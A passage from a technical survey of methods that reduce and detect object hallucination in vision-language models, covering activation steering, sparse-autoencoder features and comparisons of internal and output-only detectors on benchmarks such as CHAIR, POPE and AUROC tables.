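4. Create two new images with an inpainting model, one that keeps only this part and one that keeps only the background.
5. Run the VLM on both and subtract the background's hidden states from those of the selected part.
6. Add half of this difference to the original hidden states at every layer.

Unlike a dataset average, this vector can contain information about a particular object. If the user asks about the colour of a microwave, the vector emphasises the microwave over the rest of the kitchen.

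The first step is a questionable test for hallucination. Suppose "phone" has a probability of 80% with the image and 5% without it. If all other words are treated as one alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which VLI uses to measure the difference, is about 0.33, well above the threshold of 0.1 for intervening. But the image strongly supports "phone", so the word is probably correct. If "microwave" has a probability of 70% with the image and 65% without it, the divergence is only about 0.001 and VLI doesn't intervene, although the word may come entirely from context. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues interpreted the same kind of comparison in the opposite way, treating a word as suspect if changing the image makes little difference. VLI may therefore work mainly by strengthening words that already have visual support.

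Liu, Yang and colleagues tested VLI on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions with answers judged by GPT-4. VLI reduced the hallucination rate from 58.3% to 45.6% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 40.6% to 34.4% on Qwen3-VL. With VTI, the rates were 51.0% on LLaVA-1.5 and 36.5% on Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL hallucinated in six fewer answers with VLI than without modification, and in two fewer than with VTI.

VLI also flattens the word probabilities when it classifies the model as overconfident. Removing this step raised LLaVA's hallucination rate from 45.6% to 47.1%. But the experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, and flattening doesn't change which word that is. The difference may therefore be noise, for example in GPT-4's judgements, in which case other differences of this size would be doubtful too.

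The method needs several runs of the VLM and an inpainting model. Liu, Yang and colleagues run these in parallel to save time, but this takes considerably more GPU memory.

### Gains on captions

The table compares results on LLaVA-1.5-7B with captions of up to 512 tokens. Each cell gives the value without steering, then the value with steering. VTI appears twice, first with results from Wu and colleagues' test and then with results from Yin and colleagues' comparison.

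| Method | Images | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTI | 100 | 54.0% → 35.0% | 15.8% → 15.6% |
| VTI | 500 | 51.0% → 35.8% | 15.2% → 11.1% |
| REVIS | 100 | 54.0% → 30.0% | 15.8% → 14.2% |
| DMAS | 500 | 51.0% → 30.8% | 15.2% → 11.4% |
| HIRE | 500 | 51.3% → 30.2% | 16.8% → 9.7% |

The three newer methods reach nearly the same CHAIR_S but differ in CHAIR_I. REVIS cut CHAIR_S, the share of captions with a hallucination, almost in half, but it cut CHAIR_I, the share of object mentions that are hallucinated, by only a tenth. Captions that mention fewer objects would produce this pattern, because each mention is another chance to make an error.

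If every object mention had the same independent chance of being wrong, the REVIS figures would imply a drop from about 4.5 to 2.3 object mentions per caption, compared with 4.3 to 3.0 for DMAS and 3.9 to 3.5 for HIRE. These rough estimates aren't reliable, because hallucinations tend to cluster in certain captions, but they suggest that listing fewer objects accounts for more of the improvement with REVIS than with HIRE.

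Newer models benefit less from steering:

| Method | Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVIS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.0% → 25.0% | 8.1% → 8.2% |
| REVIS | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% → 46.0% | 11.1% → 9.0% |
| REVIS | Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0% → 43.0% | 9.1% → 7.9% |
| REVIS | InternVL3-8B | 29.0% → 24.0% | 8.4% → 7.9% |
| REVIS | InternVL3.5-8B | 30.0% → 23.0% | 9.1% → 5.7% |
| DMAS | Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4% → 43.2% | 10.0% → 9.5% |
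| DMAS | InternVL3 | 28.4% → 26.4% | 7.6% → 6.9% |

CHAIR_S fell by at least 20 points on LLaVA-1.5, but by only 2 to 7 points on these models. Wu and colleagues used 100 images here too, so these smaller drops amount to two to seven captions. The InternVL3.5 result is the most convincing because both measures improved clearly.

### More correct and more false "yes" answers

All of these methods are reported to improve LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so the published scores also show how often the model wrongly answers "yes". The next table gives this rate for the adversarial COCO questions. Suo and colleagues don't report recall, so the HIRE values are calculated from accuracy and F1.

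| Method and model | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| REVIS, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80% → 86% | 6% → 11% |
| REVIS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% → 83% | 12% → 16% |
| DMAS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73% → 85% | 15% → 19% |
| HIRE, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74% → 83% | 14% → 15% |
| HIRE, InstructBLIP | 80% → 85% | 25% → 22% |

REVIS nearly doubled Qwen's false "yes" answers, the error that POPE was designed to measure. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 87.1% to 87.8%, because the model recognised more of the objects that were there. On LLaVA-1.5, the increases in correct and false "yes" answers almost cancel out, which looks more like a general shift towards "yes" than a better ability to tell present objects from absent ones.

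The way DMAS builds its truthfulness vectors could cause such a shift. The vectors are computed by comparing a correct answer with an incorrect one at the last token, which for many questions is the "yes" or "no". Unless "yes" and "no" are correct equally often within a cluster, the vector will also contain a preference for one of them. The shift doesn't always occur, though. On adversarial questions about images from GQA, another collection, DMAS lowered LLaVA's false "yes" rate from 29% to 23%.

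On LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, VLI's average scores over the three types of COCO question imply that the rate of false "yes" answers fell from about 18% to 7%, with little change for objects that were present. On Qwen3-VL, that rate stayed at about 2%, and accuracy rose from 91.1% to 92.6% because the model recognised more objects.

### DARE's objection to text contrasts

In *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, Lee, Lee and Park (2026) question whether comparing truthful and hallucinated captions gives the right steering direction. Under teacher forcing, the model reads a caption it did not write, but hallucinations occur when it generates its own words and each word affects the next.

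They tested this objection on Nullu, a 2025 method that edits the model's weights. Nullu collects the differences between hidden states for hallucinated and truthful captions and finds the few directions that account for most of them. With these directions as the columns of $V$, it changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = (I - V V^{\top})\, W$$

After this edit, the layer can no longer write anything along those directions. The change is permanent and doesn't slow down generation.

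Lee and colleagues first found that the true word usually remained among the model's five highest-ranked candidates, even when the model was reading a hallucinated caption. They then measured the margin between the scores of the true and hallucinated words for hallucinations in the model's own captions. Nullu hardly changed this margin in most cases. In the earlier example, steering at $\alpha = 0.25$ halved the margin between "phone" and "bench", but that was not enough to stop the model from writing "bench".

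The edit also came with a 7.5% drop in attention to the image tokens, averaged over layers 16 to 31 of LLaVA-1.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that a direction taken from text alone overlaps with directions the model needs to process images.

Text contrasts can still be useful despite these results. Nullu reduced LLaVA's CHAIR_S from 24.3% to 20.5% in the same study, so changing a few close decisions can have a visible effect. The experiments also don't cover added steering vectors, whose strength a user can increase until the margin changes sign, though doing so risks the breakdown that Wu and colleagues observed.

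DARE keeps Nullu's text contrast and adds two other sources of directions. The first is the model's own captions. When a caption contains a hallucinated object, DARE records how the hidden state changes from token to token over the last three steps up to that word. It combines the main directions of change with those from the text contrast and removes both from the feed-forward layers. The second is a set of image pairs in which an editor has removed an object from one version. The model processes both images with the same text, and DARE removes the resulting directions from the attention layers.

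The recorded changes are not compared with those that occur before real objects. Many of the same changes probably occur before any object word, for instance as the model moves from "a" to a noun. Removing them could therefore suppress object mentions in general. Recording the changes before real objects and subtracting them would address this.

The table shows CHAIR_S. The older models wrote captions of up to 64 tokens.

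| Model | Unmodified | Nullu | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.3% | 20.5% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.9% | 23.9% | 22.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0% | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.4% | 34.8% | 33.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.4% | 32.6% | 30.9% |

DARE did better than Nullu on every model, but the advantage was large only on LLaVA-1.5. The drop in attention to the image was also smaller there, at 2.3%. The main results don't include DARE's effect on the margin between true and hallucinated words, so it is unclear whether DARE fixes the problem that motivated it.

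Tests of DARE's separate components support part of the objection. On LLaVA-1.5, the text contrast alone gave a CHAIR_S of 20.5%, the model's own captions 17.6% and the image pairs 17.8%. Captions and image pairs together gave 15.6%. Adding the text contrast lowered this to 14.9%, a difference well within the reported variation of about 1.7 points. Most of DARE's benefit therefore seems to come from the captions and image pairs, which Nullu lacks.

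## Sparse autoencoder features

A mean-difference vector includes every average difference between two sets of examples. If the hallucinated captions in the sample also describe more kitchens, the vector points partly towards kitchens. Another way to find directions is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns, without labels, to represent each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Researchers can look for the features that accompany hallucination and steer along only those.

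### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, with one number for each feature:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\left(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}})\right)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest of the rest. The numbers that remain are the activations of the active features. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the directions $d_j$ of those features, each multiplied by its activation:

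$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. Some SAEs enforce sparsity with a penalty instead of TopK:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the SAE has three features: "cat" at (1, 0), "sofa" at (0, 1) and "cat on a sofa" at (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and $K = 1$, so only the highest-scoring feature stays active. For $h = (3, 4)$, the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so "cat on a sofa" stays active and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which equals $h$ exactly. For $h = (3, 3)$, the same feature scores highest at 4.2, but the decoder returns (2.52, 3.36), which differs slightly from $h$.

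Because each feature is active on few inputs, people can often name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, did this with 16 images per feature. One feature responded to corn, another to oranges and a third to dogs in Christmas hats. People can also rank inputs along a mean-difference vector, but the top ones will probably have several things in common, which makes the vector harder to name.

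An SAE can be attached to the vision encoder, where its features depend only on the image, or to the language model, where they can also describe the hidden states of the words in the caption.

### Choosing a hallucination feature and a faithful feature

Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, used an existing SAE, trained on hidden states from layer 25 of the language model in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Their method, SSL, selects two of its features:

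1. Let LLaVA-NeXT describe 4,000 COCO images and store the layer-25 hidden state of each object word, leaving out names that consist of several pieces.
2. Keep equal numbers of hallucinated and real words from each image. This gave 1,784 hidden states, of which 90% served for the selection.
3. Encode each hidden state. For every feature $j$, calculate the share of hallucinated words on which it is active, $f_j^{\text{hall}}$, and the same share for real words, $f_j^{\text{real}}$.
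4. Take the feature with the largest $f_j^{\text{hall}} - f_j^{\text{real}}$ as the hallucination feature, and the one with the largest difference in the other direction as the faithful feature.

A feature that is active on 40% of hallucinated words and 15% of real ones would score 0.25.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to understand the features, and Hua and colleagues identify the two selected features only by their numbers, 36992 and 47230. Balancing the words within each image keeps the procedure from selecting features that only indicate a difficult image. But it doesn't balance the words' positions, and hallucinated words tend to come later in a caption, so the procedure could also select a feature that reflects position.

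During generation, SSL adds the faithful direction to the image tokens and subtracts the hallucination direction from the caption tokens, at one layer. With $x_v$ for an image token and $x_o$ for a caption token, the changes are

$$x_v \leftarrow x_v + \gamma \frac{\lVert x_v \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{faith}} \rVert}\, d_{\text{faith}}, \qquad x_o \leftarrow x_o - \gamma \frac{\lVert x_o \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{hall}} \rVert}\, d_{\text{hall}}$$

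The fractions make the added vector exactly $\gamma$ times as long as the hidden state. These changes are large. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the value for LLaVA-1.5, adding the vector turns a hidden state perpendicular to the direction by about 39 degrees.

SSL is ordinary steering with two fixed vectors taken from the SAE. It doesn't run the SAE during generation or check whether either feature is active.

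### Results on CHAIR and POPE

Hua and colleagues tested SSL on 500 COCO images with five random seeds. Each cell gives the value with greedy decoding, then the value with SSL.

| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Average caption length | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6% → 25.2% | 8.0% → 6.5% | 166 → 163 | 89.1% → 89.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% → 41.1% | 14.2% → 12.0% | 83 → 82 | 85.0% → 85.4% |
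| InstructBLIP-7B | 45.4% → 38.5% | 13.1% → 11.5% | 92 → 103 | 85.4% → 85.2% |

SSL reduced hallucination on all three models and shortened captions by at most 2%. On LLaVA-NeXT, beam search alone reached a CHAIR_S of 27.2%, only 2 points worse than SSL, and the standard deviations across seeds were 1.2 to 1.5 points. On LLaVA-1.5, SSL's 41% is a modest result, since the methods in the previous section reached about 30 to 36%. SSL has a negligible effect on POPE.

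GPT-4o also rated the accuracy and detail of answers to LLaVA-Bench questions from 1 to 10. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy fell from 5.3 to 4.7. For LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy hardly changed, but detail fell from 6.0 to 5.3. Only InstructBLIP improved on both. With 60 questions, these differences may be noise, but they don't support the claim that SSL makes answers more accurate in general.

Stronger steering lowers CHAIR further, but the captions eventually break down. On LLaVA-NeXT, $\gamma = 1$ cut CHAIR_S to 13.3% with captions of nearly normal length, and $\gamma = 1.5$ cut it to 2.6% with captions a third as long. On InstructBLIP, $\gamma = 0.6$ gave a CHAIR_S of 0.8% with captions averaging 350 words or tokens, which must have mentioned almost no COCO objects. Hua and colleagues don't report recall, so it is unclear how many real objects the captions lost at the settings they recommend.

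They also present scaling by length as important to the method, because a fixed multiplier worked less well (47.2% against 41.1% on LLaVA-1.5). But they set the fixed multiplier to the same number as $\gamma$, without scaling it up to the length of the hidden state, so the fixed version was probably much weaker. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether adapting the strength to each token helps.

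The most surprising result is that the directions transfer between models. The SAE comes from layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT, but SSL steers at layer 16 of that model, layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5 and layer 8 of InstructBLIP. A direction need not keep its meaning in a different layer, let alone a different model. LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, so after steering at layer 31, at most one layer of attention can still use the changed image tokens. Nearly all of the effect on this model must therefore come from the caption tokens.

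One possible explanation is that the models represent something related to hallucination in similar directions. Another is that a large push in any of many directions makes a model mention fewer doubtful objects. Reversing both signs increased hallucination on all three models, which favours the first explanation. Steering with random features of the same length would be a better test, but Hua and colleagues used random features only in their detection experiment.

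### Contrasting clean and noisy images

Lyu and colleagues attached their SAE to the vision encoder and trained it on image features from ImageNet. The SAE has about 65,000 features, of which about 20 are active at a time. Ten features were among the 20 most active for every image they examined. These "always-on" features respond to general textures and colours. The others are specific to certain images and often correspond to recognisable objects.

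To find out which features matter, Lyu and colleagues set groups of them to zero and asked LLaVA-1.5 the random POPE questions. Accuracy was 84.6% originally and 84.7% without the always-on features, but fell to 63.1% without the image-specific ones. They conclude that disrupting image-specific features causes hallucination. But the F1 scores imply that "yes" answers fell from 87% to 50% for objects that were present and rose only from 18% to 24% for absent ones, so removing the features mostly made the model miss real objects.

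The random-feature control, which left accuracy at 84.3%, is also weak. Lyu and colleagues drew these features from outside the 20 most active, so most were probably already at or near zero.

Individual examples offer better evidence that visual features can cause hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a tennis ball near a player's racket and a fork on a table. In both cases, the SAE feature for the missing object was active in the vision encoder. When Lyu and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model correctly answered that the object was absent. These errors were present before the language model received the image, whereas such errors are usually attributed to the preceding text.

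These corrections required someone to know which object was wrong. Contrastive Neuron Steering (CNS) is meant to work without that knowledge:

1. Encode the clean image and a noisy copy to get the feature activations $z$ and $z'$.
2. Calculate the difference $\Delta z = z - z'$ and set it to zero for the always-on features.
3. Add the difference to the clean activations, $\tilde{z} = z + \lambda\, \Delta z$, and decode the result into new image features for the language model.

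With $\lambda = 1$, the best value tested, a sheep feature with an activation of 10 in the clean image and 4 in the noisy one rises to 16. A dog feature with an activation of 2 in the clean image and 3 in the noisy one falls to 1. CNS therefore strengthens any feature that noise weakens, including false activations. If noise weakens the tennis-ball feature, for example, CNS makes the hallucinated ball more prominent.

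The improvements on captions are small. Lyu and colleagues sampled captions of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.1% → 51.2% | 16.4% → 14.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.4% → 47.6% | 14.7% → 13.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 57.4% → 52.2% | 17.6% → 15.2% |
| Qwen-VL | 52.1% → 48.7% | 16.7% → 14.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.2% → 29.2% | 10.9% → 9.6% |

On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5's coverage rose from 51.0% to 52.4% while its CHAIR score fell from 7.8% to 7.1%, so CNS doesn't seem to reduce hallucination by making captions less complete. It takes only 14% more time, because the noisy image passes through the vision encoder but not the language model. Comparisons with other methods are less reliable, because PAI, for example, scored 53.1% on LLaVA-1.5 in this test but 24 to 47% in the studies discussed earlier.

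CNS raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial POPE questions from 75.9% to 79.2%. The F1 scores imply that the share of present objects the model recognised rose from 87% to 92%, while false "yes" answers fell only from 35% to 34%. On the random questions, false "yes" answers fell from 18% to 13%. CNS therefore helps the model recognise objects that are present, but does little to stop it from reporting the absent objects that fit the scene best.

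### Features linked to visual processing

*SAVE* (Park et al., 2025) chooses features in the language model by whether they indicate that the model is processing visual information. It finds these "visual understanding features" with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. For LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT), according to the supplement, the absent objects come from GPT-3.5, which lists three objects that are likely to appear in the scene. This is sensible because a feature that only reflects which objects suit a scene shouldn't distinguish a plausible absent object from one that is present.

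SAVE then steers the model along the selected features. The published code can add the features linked to correct answers, subtract those linked to hallucination, or do both. Its example command does both at layer 24.

Steering in this way makes uncertain object words less likely and increases attention to the image tokens. Park and colleagues attribute the drop in hallucination to these effects. More attention to the image could help the model check whether an object is present, but suppressing uncertain words also removes mentions of real objects that are small or partly hidden. Measuring coverage at several steering strengths would help show which effect dominates.

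### Features as detectors

Of these three groups, only Hua and colleagues report a detection score for hallucinated words. They trained a logistic regression on the activations of their two features and tested it on the held-out 10% of words. The faithful feature alone classified 69.5% correctly, the hallucination feature alone 66.7%, and both together 73.0%; guessing would give 50%. These percentages fit a test set of 174 words, in which case adding the hallucination feature to the faithful one yielded only six more correct classifications.

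Random features scored about 50%, but any given SAE feature is inactive on most words, so a random one provides almost no information. A probe trained on the full hidden states of the same words would be a more informative baseline because it would show how much of the available information the two features capture.

Lyu and colleagues use the features only to steer the model, not to detect hallucinations. Their examples suggest a limit for detectors built on vision encoder features. The features for a fork and a tennis ball were active in photographs without those objects, so a detector that relied on them would wrongly classify both objects as present. The logit lens fails in the same way when an image patch showing papaya decodes to "apple".

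### Are SAE directions better than dense ones?

The obvious test of SSL would be to compare it with steering along a dense vector, the mean difference between the representations of the same hallucinated and real words, which requires no SAE and almost no extra work. Hua and colleagues instead compare SSL with decoding methods such as OPERA. Lyu and colleagues don't include a dense vector either, so neither study can show that the SAE was necessary.

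Some indirect evidence favours SAE directions. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pach and colleagues in which SAE directions preserved the rest of a scene better than mean-difference vectors did. That result concerns how precisely one can edit a described scene, not whether the captions contain fewer hallucinations.

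In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steer LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B to abstain when the image, the question or the answer options don't allow a correct answer. They built multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option from GQA images and kept those the model answered correctly. Using these questions, they selected three features that were more active when the model abstained and three that were more active when it answered. To steer the model, they add the first three to the prompt's hidden states and subtract the other three.

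The strength depends on the input. With $u$ for the average activation of the abstention features at the last prompt token, Dr. No multiplies the steering vector by

$$g = \sigma\left(\frac{u - \tau}{T}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ lies halfway between the average $u$ of unanswerable questions and the average $u$ of answerable ones, and $T$ is a quarter of the distance between those averages. A typical unanswerable question therefore gets 88% of the full strength, and a typical answerable one gets 12%.

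The dense baseline uses the same steering formula without the SAE. UNK-VQA scores are the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. MM-UPD scores are the share of question pairs, one answerable and one unanswerable, in which the model handles both correctly.

| Method | UNK-VQA | MM-UPD |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| Random SAE features | 35.6% | 38.1% |
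| Dense direction | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| Dr. No | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Rejecting answers with a low log-probability | 36.7% | 48.1% |

The selected features clearly matter, because random ones had almost no effect. Their advantage over the dense direction is much less certain. It is half a point on UNK-VQA and 4 points on MM-UPD, where the 95% interval for Dr. No (38.4 to 46.9%) includes the dense result. Hasanov and colleagues don't give an interval for the difference itself, which could be narrower.

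The cause of any difference is also unclear, because the paper doesn't specify how the dense direction was built or whether its strength depended on the input. If Dr. No alone adapted its strength to the input, that could explain its lead, since a dense direction can be given a similar rule. Even adding a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option reached 38.0% on UNK-VQA at its best setting. On MM-UPD, the simple output-only score beat both kinds of steering.

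Dr. No also shows that a feature's detection score can be misleading. At layer 24, one feature separated abstentions from answers with an AUROC of 99.8%. But Hasanov and colleagues measured this on the same examples they used to select the feature, and the abstention group contained only questions on which the model chose "Unanswerable". The feature may therefore just represent the answer the model was about to give. On new questions, the selected features were best at detecting mismatches between image, question and options, and worst when only the correct option was missing.

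### Training, labels and reconstruction

Training an SAE takes much more data and compute than finding a mean difference, which needs only a few hundred examples. Park and colleagues trained theirs for LLaVA-1.6 on 1.5 billion tokens. Lyu and colleagues used 100,000 batches of 4,096 vectors, about 410 million in total, though a single 48 GB graphics card was enough. A suite that covers many layers and models requires far more compute. Kravets and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, took about 20% of the compute used for GPT-3, and that relabelling the features of the 2-billion-parameter model alone would take about half a million requests to a language model.

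Researchers don't need to train an SAE if someone has already published a suitable one. Hua and colleagues could find only one fully open SAE for a VLM, so theirs came from a single layer of one model. For Dr. No, SAEs were already available for every layer of its LLaVA model, and steering increased running time by about 1% and memory use by half a gigabyte. SAEs for a vision encoder are easier to share across VLMs, because several VLMs use the same encoder.

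Reconstruction error matters for some interventions but not others. SSL and Dr. No add a direction to the original hidden state, so whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place. CNS decodes the changed activations, which can lose that information unless the method adds it back. The loss seems small in Lyu and colleagues' test, where LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points after they set random features to zero.

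Errors are larger when an SAE trained on text is applied to image tokens. Kravets and colleagues found that text SAEs reconstruct image tokens poorly in early layers. The fit improves in later layers in Gemma models, but not in Llama-3.1-8B. They train the VLM's connector with the reconstruction error as an additional loss, so that image tokens fit the existing SAE. After this training, the features most active on image tokens matched something in the image about three times as often. Like logit-lens supervision, this method changes the model, so it can't explain an existing one. It also slightly reduced a small Gemma model's performance on standard benchmarks.

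A feature's label may not be accurate for every input. Kravets and colleagues point out that a feature that responds to photographs of dogs might represent dogs in general, one breed or something the dogs are doing. A concept can also be spread over several features. Lyu and colleagues removed chairs from a caption by applying a strength of −30 to the chair feature, but removing dogs required up to −100 because the SAE had learned separate features for different breeds and poses. In another scene, applying −10 to each of three dog features worked better than applying −100 to one.

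An active feature also does not reliably show where an object is. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the image token with the highest activation for an object's feature lay inside the object's box. With a small Gemma model, it did in 93% of cases when the vision encoder was DINOv2, but in only 20% with CLIP, the type of encoder in LLaVA-1.5. CLIP did better with larger language models but remained well below DINOv2. With an encoder like CLIP, a "cat" feature may be most active on a patch of background, so suppressing it only where the cat appears to be could leave most of the cat's representation intact.

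## How far internal signals beat output-only detectors

Unlike output-only detectors, internal detectors need access to the model's weights. The accuracy gained from this access varies greatly between studies. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, internal confidence beat the output probability of the object word by 21 AUROC points in a test by Jiang and colleagues, 9 in one by Park and Li, and 6 in one by Chen and colleagues.

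### Why the published gaps differ

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, who developed PAS, and Wen and colleagues, who developed CADMP, tested the same scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows all five results on COCO captions, as AUROC in percent. Output probability and negative log-likelihood count as one score because they rank the mentions in the same order. The last column gives the best internal detector that doesn't need a trained classifier.

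| Study | Output probability | Entropy | Internal confidence | Best untrained internal detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 47 | not tested | 68 | 68 (internal confidence) |
| Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | 56.5 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 84.2 (PAS) |
| Park and Li | 63.7 | 64.0 | 72.9 | 83.7 (GLSim) |
| Wen and colleagues | 71.5 | 72.6 | 76.5 | 80.9 (SVAR) |
| Chen and colleagues | 72.4 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 84.0 (PAS) |

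Studies disagree about the size of the lead mostly because scores for the baseline, output probability, vary by 25 points between them, while scores for internal confidence vary by 11. Entropy is just as easy to obtain as output probability and did better in every study that tested both. Internal confidence beats entropy by only 3 to 9 points, and the best internal detector beats it by 8 to 20. The 20-point lead comes from the paper that introduced the winning detector. The 11-point lead reported by Chen and colleagues is more credible because they weren't testing a detector of their own.

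Jiang and colleagues used an unusual baseline. When an object's name had several tokens, they scored the object by the highest probability among them. Suppose LLaVA writes "dining" with a probability of 30%. "Table" then follows almost automatically, at 99%, so the object scores 99% even though the model's confidence in it was low. If hallucinated objects have multi-token names more often than real ones, this could explain an AUROC below 50%. Park and Li avoid the problem by scoring only the first token, as do Chen and colleagues.

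These two later studies used nearly the same procedure, with 5,000 COCO images, greedy decoding, captions of up to 512 tokens and only the first mention of each object scored. These shared settings can't explain why their baselines differ by almost 9 points. Scoring only first mentions is also unlikely to explain why both baselines beat the one in the original study. A repeated word is usually easy to predict, and models repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones, so leaving out repeats should make output probability a slightly worse detector.

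Word matching is a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier studies scored an object at the first place its token appears. If "tablecloth" comes before "table", the table may get the score for "tablecloth". This error affects output-only scores, which are taken from one position in the text, but not internal confidence, which doesn't depend on position.

Word matching can't fully explain the difference, because internal confidence also rose by 6 points between the two studies. The images or labels must also differ. Park and Li counted 21.7% of LLaVA's mentions as hallucinated, while Chen and colleagues counted 25.1%. The latter also left out the word "orange", but this probably matters little for LLaVA, since the colour mainly caused errors in captions from Qwen3VL and InternVL2.

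Internal confidence's lead over output probability also narrowed for InstructBLIP, from 28 points in the original study to 17 in Park and Li's and 7 in Chen and colleagues'.

### Why AUPRC values don't match

Comparing AUPRC scores can't settle the disagreement, because the papers count different things as positives. Jiang and colleagues count real objects, as do Park and Li, while Chen and colleagues count hallucinations. In the earlier example with 20 mentions, the detector ranked the three hallucinations first, third and sixth, for an AUPRC of 72% against a chance level of 15%. With the 17 real objects as positives, the same ranking reversed gives an AUPRC of 99% against a chance level of 85%.

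GLSim's results on LLaVA-1.5-7B show the same effect. Its AUROC was almost identical in the two later studies, at 83.7% and 83.5%, but its AUPRC was 94.2% in Park and Li's test and 60.7% in Chen and colleagues'.

Adjusting for chance doesn't make the two values comparable. GLSim covers 73% of the distance between chance and a perfect score in Park and Li's version, but only 48% in the other version. Even a mediocre ranking has high precision when real objects are the positives and make up most of the data, whereas every false alarm near the top of the ranking noticeably lowers the score when hallucinations are the positives.

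### The lead shrinks on Objects365

Park and Li's benchmark compares two output-only scores with four internal detectors on two datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent on COCO, then on Objects365.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 63.7 → 62.9 | 63.1 → 59.4 | 59.4 → 56.7 | 60.4 → 58.9 |
| Entropy | 64.0 → 63.3 | 63.2 → 59.1 | 60.6 → 57.3 | 62.9 → 60.7 |
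| Internal confidence | 72.9 → 68.7 | 71.0 → 65.5 | 75.7 → 68.5 | 69.1 → 64.4 |
| SVAR | 74.7 → 64.9 | 75.2 → 63.5 | 83.6 → 71.0 | 70.7 → 60.6 |
| Contextual Lens | 75.4 → 63.2 | 78.7 → 62.1 | 84.9 → 70.2 | 69.5 → 59.6 |
| GLSim | 83.7 → 72.6 | 84.8 → 70.4 | 87.0 → 74.8 | 83.0 → 69.7 |

From COCO to Objects365, the output-only scores drop by at most about 4 points, internal confidence by 4 to 7, and SVAR, Contextual Lens and GLSim by 10 to 17. On Objects365, SVAR and Contextual Lens have almost no advantage over entropy for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Shikra. GLSim still leads on these two models, but only by about 9 points, compared with 20 on COCO.

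One possible reason is that these detectors work best with settings chosen for the dataset. When Chen and colleagues tuned them separately for each dataset, the best layers for SVAR on Qwen3VL-8B changed from 2–21 on COCO to 10–35 on Objects365, and GLSim's best weight for the global score on Gemma-4 fell from 0.7 to 0.1.

Internal signals also beat output-only detectors at finding wrong attributes and relations. Park and Li used GPT-4o to label these errors in captions of 500 images, then averaged each detector's scores over phrases such as "a red car". For attributes, LLaVA-1.5-7B's negative log-likelihood reached an AUROC of 58.6%, internal confidence 74.2% and GLSim 77.2%. For relations, the values were 57.1%, 69.4% and 70.0%. These labels come from another model, so they are less reliable than COCO's annotations.

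### Token position as a detector

None of these comparisons rules out the possibility that internal detectors succeed because hallucinations come late in captions. Chen and colleagues therefore use position alone as a detector, ignoring the image and what the caption says. They score each object word by the position of its first token in the caption, or, in a normalised version, by that position divided by the caption's length. If "car" is token 12 of 100 and "handbag" is token 80, their normalised scores are 0.12 and 0.80, so the detector rates "handbag" as more likely to be hallucinated.

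The first table compares position with two output-only and five internal detectors on captions of 5,000 COCO images, using AUROC in percent. All seven detectors use only the computation the model performs while writing the caption, and none needs a trained classifier.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen3VL-8B | InternVL2-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
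| Negative log-likelihood | 72.4 | 72.2 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 |
| Entropy | 73.4 | 73.6 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 71.9 |
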